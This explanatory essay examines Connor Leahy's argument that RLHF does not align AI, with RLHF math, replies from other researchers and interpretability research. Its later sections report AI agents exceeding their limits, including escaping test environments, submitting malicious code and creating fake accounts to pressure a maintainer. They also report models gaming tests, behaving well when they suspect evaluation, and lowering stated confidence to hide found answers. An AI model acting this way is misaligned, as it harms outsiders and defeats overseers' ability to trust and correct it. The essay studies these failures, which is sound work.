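# Connor Leahy on why RLHF and similar training do not align AI

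## How RLHF works and who Connor Leahy is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a trained language model so that it produces answers people rate more highly. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and the large AI companies still use it or similar methods. Many researchers also treat it as a method of alignment, which in the loosest sense means getting an AI system to do what people want. Connor Leahy, a German-American AI researcher and campaigner, thinks RLHF should not be called alignment.

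By Leahy's demanding standard, aligning AI means getting a powerful system that people do not understand to reliably do what they want, even on tasks they can neither fully specify nor supervise. He argues that RLHF and similar training methods change what an AI system says without giving anyone knowledge or control of the reasoning behind it. He also thinks that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a network performs from its internal numbers, will probably not mature in time to help. In his view, a real solution requires both AI systems built to be understood and a legal halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

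Leahy has built language models himself. In 2019, as a student, he built a setup in his dorm room to train a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, while OpenAI was withholding the full version. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3. Its GPT-J was the largest open model of that type in the world when it was released. In March 2022 Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour started the company Conjecture, which its *Our Story* page describes as an outgrowth of EleutherAI that set out to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI. Leahy ran Conjecture until March 2026, when he announced that the project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI as its US Director. ControlAI campaigns for a global ban on developing superintelligence and says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff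 since mid-2025.

### From text predictor to chatbot

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a network trained only to predict text. It knows a lot, but it continues the user's text instead of replying to it. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to executive orders, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further with RLHF and other methods, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

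RLHF uses human ratings because nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, and writing good answers by hand is slow. Recognizing a good answer is easier, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) counts this among the method's main advantages. The paper describes RLHF as three linked processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the language model against that reward model.

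OpenAI developed the training method behind the first ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. That step alone yields a model that answers questions. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking produces comparisons efficiently, since four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The researchers used the pairs to train the reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. It is also a language model, but its last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number.

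The last step used another 31,000 prompts, this time without human labels. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, not the internal computation that produced the answer, which is important to Leahy's objection.

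This training changed GPT-3's behavior substantially. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

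### From comparisons to scores

The reward model needs a rule that links its scores to human choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

For scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%. In training, the choices are already known, and the algorithm adjusts the reward model so that its scores make those choices as probable as possible.

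Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices about 72% of the time and other contractors' choices about 70% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would. That's respectable, but these scores only measure agreement with the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they don't equate those preferences with human values in general.

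### Tuning against the scores

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why training fails if the algorithm only maximises the score. The best strategy would be to put all probability on the single highest-scoring text, and the model would lose its fluency and variety, even if the reward model were perfect. With an imperfect reward model, the language model can also drift towards odd texts that the reward model overrates.

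Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it began. The quantity they maximize is

expected reward − β × divergence from the base model

The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes the answers that the tuned model gives and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become than it was before. It is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets the price of change: a large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward. (In practice the starting point is usually the model that has already learned from written demonstrations. The arithmetic is the same for either.)

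This objective has an exact optimum, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also use as the basis of a simpler training method. For a given prompt,

new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where r is the answer's score and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating. The base model supplies the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and tuning reweights what was already there.

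Suppose a base model threatens the user 10% of the time on some prompt. Threats score −2, all other answers score 0, and β is 1. The weight of the threats falls from 0.10 to 0.10 × exp(−2), which is about 0.0135. The other answers keep their weight of 0.90, because exp(0) is 1. The two weights add up to 0.9135, and dividing 0.0135 by that total shows that the trained model still threatens the user about 1.5% of the time.

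It may look strange that the best possible model under this objective still threatens anyone. Working out the objective for three candidate models shows why:

| Share of threats | Expected reward | Divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no tuning) | −0.2000 | 0 | −0.2000 |
| 1.5% (the optimum) | −0.0296 | 0.0608 | −0.0904 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.1054 | −0.1054 |

Removing the last threats would gain about 0.03 in reward and cost about 0.045 in divergence, so the optimum leaves them in.

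The 1.5% figure depends on the scores, β and the prompt. With β at 0.5, the share drops to 0.2%. Harsher scores or a lower β can bring it arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite score can make it exactly zero. If an unusual prompt leads the base model to threaten 99% of the time, the optimum with the same scores and β at 1 is still to threaten 93% of the time. A model can therefore look well behaved on ordinary prompts but often make threats on a rare one, even though the penalty for threats is the same.

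This is an idealized result, and real training departs from it. The reward model is a stand-in for what people want and can score a threat wrongly. In practice, the algorithm also only gets near the optimum, which Korbak and colleagues treat as a separate kind of failure. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts and trains on only a sample of them. What it does on the rest depends on generalization, meaning how behavior learned in training carries over to new situations. The true rate of threats could be well below or well above the formula's figure, and one has to measure it to find out.

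### What leading models receive now

Human raters are expensive, so developers have handed part of their work to AI. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI's ratings replace some or all of the human ones. The best-known version, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), uses written principles. A language model answers a multiple-choice question about which of two responses better fits a principle, and its choices become the training data on harmlessness. People still supply the comparisons on helpfulness. As in RLHF, developers then train a reward model on the comparisons and tune a language model against it.

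Later, for *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), researchers trained one reward model on 97,706 AI-made comparisons alone, and another on the same set plus an equal number of human comparisons on helpfulness, so that making the tuned model harmless would not make it useless. Human judgment still plays a part even when AI makes all the comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that whoever writes the principles builds some of their own preferences into them, and describes a variant in which a representative body chooses the principles instead.

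Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its objective has the same optimum as RLHF's, so the worked case above applies to it too.

A bigger change has come from training on tasks that a computer can check, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, and it earns a reward if the answer is right or the code works, so no one has to predict what people like. In late 2024, Tülu 3's training used the technique on only about 10,000 prompts. Training DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the technique famous, took 147,000 hours of processor time for this stage, about 5% of what went into its base model, and the share has grown quickly since. Base models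 trained this way on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and their scores also rise on other reasoning tests. The reward usually depends on the final result, although some developers also score the intermediate steps.

In several leading recipes of 2026, developers go further and train a set of specialist models, each with heavy reinforcement learning in its own field, then merge their skills into one model. Lambert lists nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Developers have continued to use preference training alongside these methods. The final round of DeepSeek R1's training combined checkable problems with preference-based reward models, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the model's training text.

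## Leahy's argument against RLHF, the replies and the evidence

Leahy objected to RLHF in a 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*. When the interviewer asked whether RLHF could lead to systems that are at least somewhat safe, he said there was no chance. He accepts RLHF as a way to make a product nicer but objects to calling it progress on alignment.

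### What a thumbs-down teaches

Suppose a model threatens a user and a rater gives the answer a thumbs-down. The developer wants the model to learn "do not threaten users", but in Leahy's examples the thumbs-down also fits "do not get caught threatening users", "use fewer periods" and "do not use the word green". He expects the model to learn a mixture of these and many other lessons. Nobody can tell from the adjusted parameters what the mixture is, so nobody can predict how the model will behave in situations unlike those in its training. Leahy compares RLHF to clicker training an alien, and the trained model to the tiger of the magicians Siegfried and Roy, which was tame for years until it mauled one of them.

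More ratings would remove some of these lessons. If raters also reject threats that don't contain the word "green" and approve friendly answers that do, a model that just avoids the word will score badly. The lesson about getting caught is much harder to remove. It differs from the intended lesson only when raters miss a threat, and they can't penalize a threat they miss, so more ratings of the same kind would fit both lessons equally well. Developers can give raters better tools or set up tests where the truth is already known, but Leahy's definition of alignment covers tasks that people cannot supervise at all.

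The interviewer asked whether RLAIF, where an AI does the rating, might scale better. Leahy asked in return where the safety was supposed to come from. In his view, no step deals with a system that keeps getting smarter and whose goals people cannot read or change. An AI rater can check far more answers than a person, but it is another trained network, so the same doubt applies to what it has learned. Leahy calls this a shell game with the difficulty. He cites a saying from cryptography that anyone can invent a code too complicated for them to break.

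Leahy uses two analogies for the gap between better behavior and safety. In the first, a developer paints a smiley face on a system that is dangerous underneath, and making the face 10% larger than a competitor's doesn't help. This recalls a drawing popular among AI researchers of a language model as a monster behind a small smiley-face mask. In the second, someone hides a password file two folders deep. Some attackers won't look there, so the file is safer in a trivial sense, but Leahy doesn't count that as security. He would count weak encryption as progress, because it at least attempts to solve the right problem and people can then work on its flaws.

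### The security mindset and Leahy's test

Leahy's password comparison is based on the security mindset, which means treating a system as unsafe until there is good reason to believe it is safe. He admits that nobody can apply this to everything, but he thinks it is right for superintelligence because such a system would be looking for flaws. A small hole in a wall may be harmless if things only hit the wall at random, but not if something very capable is searching for a way through. The interviewer objected that hackers break into ordinary software all the time and the world survives. Leahy answered that it survives because those systems are too limited to end it.

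He also said it would prove OpenAI was doing something right if nobody on the internet could find a prompt that makes the model say something OpenAI doesn't want it to say. He allows exceptions only if the developer has a theory that explains why they are harmless. No current model is known to pass this test.

The test may not measure what Leahy cares about most. A user who tricks a model into writing something forbidden has shown that the model is easy to manipulate, but the model may still have no harmful aims of its own, just as an honest employee can fall for a con man. A model could also refuse every hostile request and still do something its maker never wanted during an ordinary task. Leahy treats the test as a minimum. OpenAI was trying to stop its models from saying certain things, and if its technique fails at that with a weak model, he sees no reason to trust it with a superintelligent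 one. That is a fair point about the technique's reliability, but it doesn't show what a model does when nobody is attacking it.

### Ignorance and pessimism

Leahy says in the interview that the lessons of RLHF may generalize ("maybe it does"), but that nobody has grounds to expect it. He is claiming that no theory predicts the training will generalize well, which is different from claiming that it *will* generalize badly. The thumbs-down example establishes only the first claim, because it shows that many lessons fit the feedback but not how likely each one is.

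The security mindset is a rule for how to act when you don't know the outcome, so it doesn't close this gap. Someone who accepts it and thinks superintelligence could kill everyone has enough reason not to rely on RLHF to build one, even if the training might well have worked. But Leahy's "no chance" is a forecast, which he needs to support with evidence about how trained models behave.

Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of RLHF, accepts much of Leahy's diagnosis but rejects his forecast. Leahy guessed correctly in the interview that Christiano wouldn't call RLHF a solution to alignment. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano writes that people will find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and that a model might behave well until it can cause trouble too quickly for anyone to correct. He also rejects equating progress on RLHF with progress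 on alignment.

Christiano worked on RLHF because he thought researchers needed a basic method before they could study its failures or build anything better. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques as RLHF. Before 2017, he says, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He also answers the worry behind the smiley face, that RLHF covers up problems. Researchers can still train models without it, and he thinks RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models that mislead their overseers, which researchers can then study.

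He disagrees most sharply with pessimists about how much their arguments prove. He writes that almost all of the difficulties arise somewhere beyond human-level ability, and nobody knows how far beyond. Whether models will learn to fake good behavior despite simple countermeasures is, to him, an open empirical question. He thinks the existing arguments make this plausible but can't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

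Some researchers have since become more optimistic than that. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models come to understand human values fairly well by learning to predict human text. If so, a model is more likely to learn some lessons from a thumbs-down than others. The base model already has the idea "do not threaten people", so the feedback only has to bring it out, whereas a rule about the word "green" would be a strange thing to learn. This is a good reply to Leahy's sillier examples, but it works less well against "do not get caught", since human writing is also full of people who behave only while someone is watching.

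Garriga-Alonso also thinks developers can fail many times and learn from their failures. He argues that new models cost too much and improve too gradually for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He finds current models more aligned than he had expected, and he hopes weaker, trusted models can be used to monitor stronger ones.

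Other researchers in the same article think the hardest part is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agree that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem, and Leahy would say the same. Evidence from today's models can show how often training produces behavior its designers didn't intend, and whether they can then fix it, but it can't settle whether people can oversee smarter systems.

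### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their data as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues.

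*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the experiment's two important controls. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, so the flaws alone can't explain the result. What the model learned from insecure code seems to have depended on the reason the conversation implied for writing it.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data did show significant misalignment when the test questions included cues from the training prompts. They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25%. With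 the same formatting instruction, the rate was still about 22% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations could also pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

This is close to Leahy's password file, because the bad behavior is still there but ordinary tests don't cover the situations where it appears. It also supports his claim about ignorance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 training datasets and found that the broad effect was real, because matched control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost none of it. But the paper describes the reasons for the effect as still contested, and notes that the measured rates depend heavily on the questions and on which AI model grades the answers.

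None of this shows that RLHF itself generalizes badly. Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate deliberately bad answers, which no developer would choose to do. The result may even be somewhat reassuring, because a model that generalizes from bad code to bad conduct in general has in some sense grouped the two together, and the effects of training on good conduct might spread just as widely. But experiments with bad data can't confirm that.

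### Agents that attacked outsiders

Leahy's own recent example is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to Ashby's account of a talk with him in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (2026), an AI system broke out of the isolated environment where it was taking a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers. Leahy blames reinforcement learning, which he says produces systems that lie and cheat to get their reward and care about nothing else. He is now predicting that the training will generalize badly, which goes well beyond his 2023 argument about thumbs-downs.

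The incident shows that a system can do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, but not how common this is or how much the training is to blame. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Center, compares the incident with similar ones elsewhere and says the failure they shared was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

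One of those other incidents has since been studied in much more detail. Also in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Nobody had prompted the model to attack outsiders, so Leahy's test of hostile prompts could miss this kind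 of failure.

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character. To find out whether it would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real, the institute's researchers replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They inserted up to 16 clarifications into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The researchers then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

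After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

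This is strong evidence for the part of Leahy's argument that separates what a model says from what it does. Mythos 5 answered a direct question correctly, but its answer did not predict how it acted on a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They call the evidence for this indirect, since they don't know the details of the training. If they are right, much of the problem may come from reinforcement learning on tasks and not from human feedback.

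The researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them to see how widespread the behavior was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
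| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Some of these figures may not hold in other settings. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may behave differently in a real exercise. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but the main reason it wrote down for holding back was practical obstacles, so it might attack where there are fewer of them. Anthropic's newer models mostly gave a better reason, that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Taken at face value, that reason counts against Leahy's picture of systems that care only about reward.

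The drop from 60% to 1% or less in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 is weaker evidence for current methods than it looks. The newer models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and models with that suspicion generally didn't attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Training may have taught the newer models not to attack outsiders, or only not to attack them when someone might be testing. This is a new form of Leahy's "do not get caught" ambiguity, since a low attack rate in a test fits both lessons. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the drop is due to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause.

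The problem hasn't become easier with newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior.

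### Fixes that carry over to new tests

The best evidence against Leahy comes from an attempt to repair known failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work as alignment researchers. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and saw how the result scored on three to five benchmarks. They couldn't copy behavior from a stronger model.

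For each failure, the researchers kept one additional benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods reduced the bad behavior in almost all of a set of open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke it. So these repairs generalized, in the ordinary sense that they worked on tests nobody had trained for. But when the agents optimized against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

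The agents also did better than experienced safety researchers, according to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Twenty-eight researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method won on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

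These results make it hard to argue that there is never any reason to expect alignment training to generalize. A developer who has seen a method work on hidden tests, on larger models and in new conversations has some reason to expect it to work again in similar cases. Leahy asks for a causal theory that would also cover very different cases, and the results don't amount to one. The experiment covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark. They also didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which leading models now undergo.

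A monitor also caught 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In most cases, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe even if the AI agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

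## Whether interpretability will be ready in time

A model that has learned not to threaten people and a model that has learned not to get caught can give the same answers in every test. Researchers might be able to tell them apart with mechanistic interpretability, which examines the computation behind the answers. Leahy thinks much better of it than of RLHF. In an April 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that Conjecture worked on interpretability and that he recommended it to people who wanted to help with AI safety but didn't know where to start. He also expected interpretability to be very hard and had doubts about much of the work being done at the time.

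He also said that interpretability "doesn't solve alignment", although it might supply tools for building an aligned system. An engineer who can see that a model is planning to deceive its users still has to work out how to build one that isn't.

Leahy thinks a neural network is a black box only relative to what the observer knows. People who run a model can look up every number in it, but they lack a theory of what the numbers do. Someone with a good enough theory and enough computing power in their head could see the same network as a white box. Leahy therefore thinks it is possible to understand neural networks, but that people will run out of time to do it.

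Leahy expected interpretability to come too late. When he gave the interview, researchers were just beginning to make sense of some clusters of neurons in GPT-2, a model from 2019. He also expected cognitive emulation, Conjecture's own plan for AI that reasons in steps people can follow, to come too late, and he didn't expect RLHF ever to work. He acknowledged that a slowdown in AI development or some extraordinary breakthrough could change the outcome.

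He was harsher in a talk at MIT in March 2023. In his summary of it, *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (2023), he argued that interpretability research would by default probably do more harm than good. His political reason was that companies have little incentive to use what they learn for oversight when they could use it to make their systems more capable. His technical reason was that an advanced AI will keep learning, interact with its surroundings and move much of its thinking outside the network, so reading the network alone won't explain what it does. This fits today's agents fairly well. For example, Mythos 5 was relying on a written summary of its earlier work when it attacked a software maintainer.

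### Splitting a network's activity into features

Most neurons in a language model respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Researchers try to undo this by rewriting the neurons' activity as a sum of "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept.

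Suppose two neurons have to carry three concepts. The network represents "cat" as (1, 0), meaning that the first neuron fires and the second doesn't. It represents "chair" as (0, 1) and "bread" as (0.6, 0.8). A researcher now observes the activity (0.6, 0.8). This could be bread at strength 1, but it could also be cat at strength 0.6 plus chair at strength 0.8, since both add up exactly. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to translate activity into features and back, chooses between such readings by minimizing

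reconstruction error + λ × sum of feature strengths

Here λ sets the penalty for using features. Both readings have zero error, but the penalty is 1 × λ for bread and 1.4 × λ for the other reading, so the autoencoder picks bread. This relies on the assumption that only a few concepts are active at any moment. If the text was about a cat on a chair, bread is the wrong reading.

Conjecture was early to show that the method could work. In December 2022, its researchers reported a test on artificial data generated from known features. Contrary to some initial expectations, a very simple single-layer autoencoder recovered those features. Sparse autoencoders soon became one of the field's main tools.

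Conjecture, however, changed course in February 2023 and made cognitive emulation its main safety proposal. It wanted to build systems whose limits people could predict, which it considered far simpler than aligning a very capable AI directly. In the interview, Leahy called the choice a compromise. He would probably have worked on a formal mathematical theory of agents if he'd had 50 years, but he didn't think he had that long. The company continued some interpretability research and published another method in May.

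### Tracing how features cause one another

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features trained to approximately reproduce what the neurons do. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final answer. They then dropped the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one answer.

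In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph describes the replacement, so they checked it by changing activity in the real model. The model's answer changed to other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and to "Sacramento" when they swapped the Texas features for California ones. So the model was using an intermediate step that didn't appear in its output, although a memorized shortcut seems to have operated alongside it.

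Lindsey and colleagues also found planning when the model wrote poems. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. They saw such features in about half of the poems they examined.

These examples were the successes. Anthropic reports that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, that even there it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and that following the steps takes a few hours of work. The research is impressive, but it is very far from a safety check on a system that acts by itself for hours.

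### Finding out what training taught

Leahy complained that nobody can know what a model learns from a thumbs-down. OpenAI researchers have since found out part of what a model learned from a different kind of training. They studied versions of GPT-4o that became broadly malicious after training on narrow sets of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activity before and after the bad training. It took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and amplified each one in the original model to see whether it caused bad behavior. Of the ten with the strongest effect, the most important was the "toxic persona" feature, which was active in every misaligned model the paper examined. Amplifying it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers,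 and suppressing it made the malicious models behave better. In some cases the feature revealed a problem before the usual tests did.

The researchers could also reverse the effect by ordinary means. The model trained on insecure code no longer showed misalignment on their test after it received 200 harmless examples.

This is the strongest single result against Leahy's pessimism. A training run had unexpectedly changed the model, and researchers could look inside, find much of the cause and weaken it. But they already knew that the model misbehaved and had 44 questions that brought the behavior out. A hidden aim that no test elicits would be harder to find this way. The repair may also be less complete than it looks, since the later work on conditional misalignment found bad behavior that survived this kind of retraining.

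### Amodei's race and DeepMind's retreat

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for optimism in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would reliably reveal lying, power seeking and other flaws, even in very advanced systems. He would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years. He cites the results on features and circuits, and an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

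By Amodei's own estimates, though, interpretability may be ready too late. His five to ten years from 2025 end between 2030 and 2035, while he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He recognized the problem and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He also called for more researchers and argued that controls on chip exports to China could give them another year or two.

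Amodei and Leahy differ more over what partial success is worth. Amodei thinks every advance makes a good outcome more likely, and that the race isn't all-or-nothing. Leahy, speaking about RLHF, said that "nature doesn't grade on a curve" and that a method that is 10% better but still not good enough leaves everyone just as dead. Which of them is right depends on the kind of failure. A scan that catches most problems would be very valuable against clumsy misbehavior in models that people can still correct, but much less valuable against a superintelligence that could work out what the scan misses.

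Google DeepMind's interpretability team became less ambitious the same year. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed its leader, Neel Nanda, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December 2025 Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Progress had disappointed them, and most existing techniques struggled with large models, long chains of reasoning and agents. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had expected detectors built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. They don't rule out that the larger goal could be reached with more time.

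Their favorite example of a smaller goal comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on the company's existing tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. They fixed a broken test without understanding much about the model. But the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness that it was being tested, so nobody knows what the rate would have been if all of it were removed.

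### The tools of 2026

Researchers now have quicker ways to read a model's activity. One is the Jacobian lens, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains in plain language. For a word such as "France", researchers calculate how small changes in the activity partway through the network would affect the model's tendency to say that word later. They average the result over about a thousand prompts to get a direction to look for. If someone asks for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens finds "France" in the model's activity, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that discards noisy measurements and finds such intermediate steps more reliably. The lens works only for concepts the model is disposed to put into words, which may not be all of its concepts.

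Another tool is the activation verbalizer, an AI trained to describe another model's activity in English. Astral Codex Ten recounts a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model accidentally came across the answers to a test. According to the verbalizer, the model decided to give the right answer with low confidence, because too much confidence would look suspicious. The model then did so. This behavior is very close to Leahy's "do not get caught", and a tool that can detect it in a real model is a serious reply to him. However, the verbalizer is itself a network that nobody fully understands, and it tends to fill gaps with guesses.

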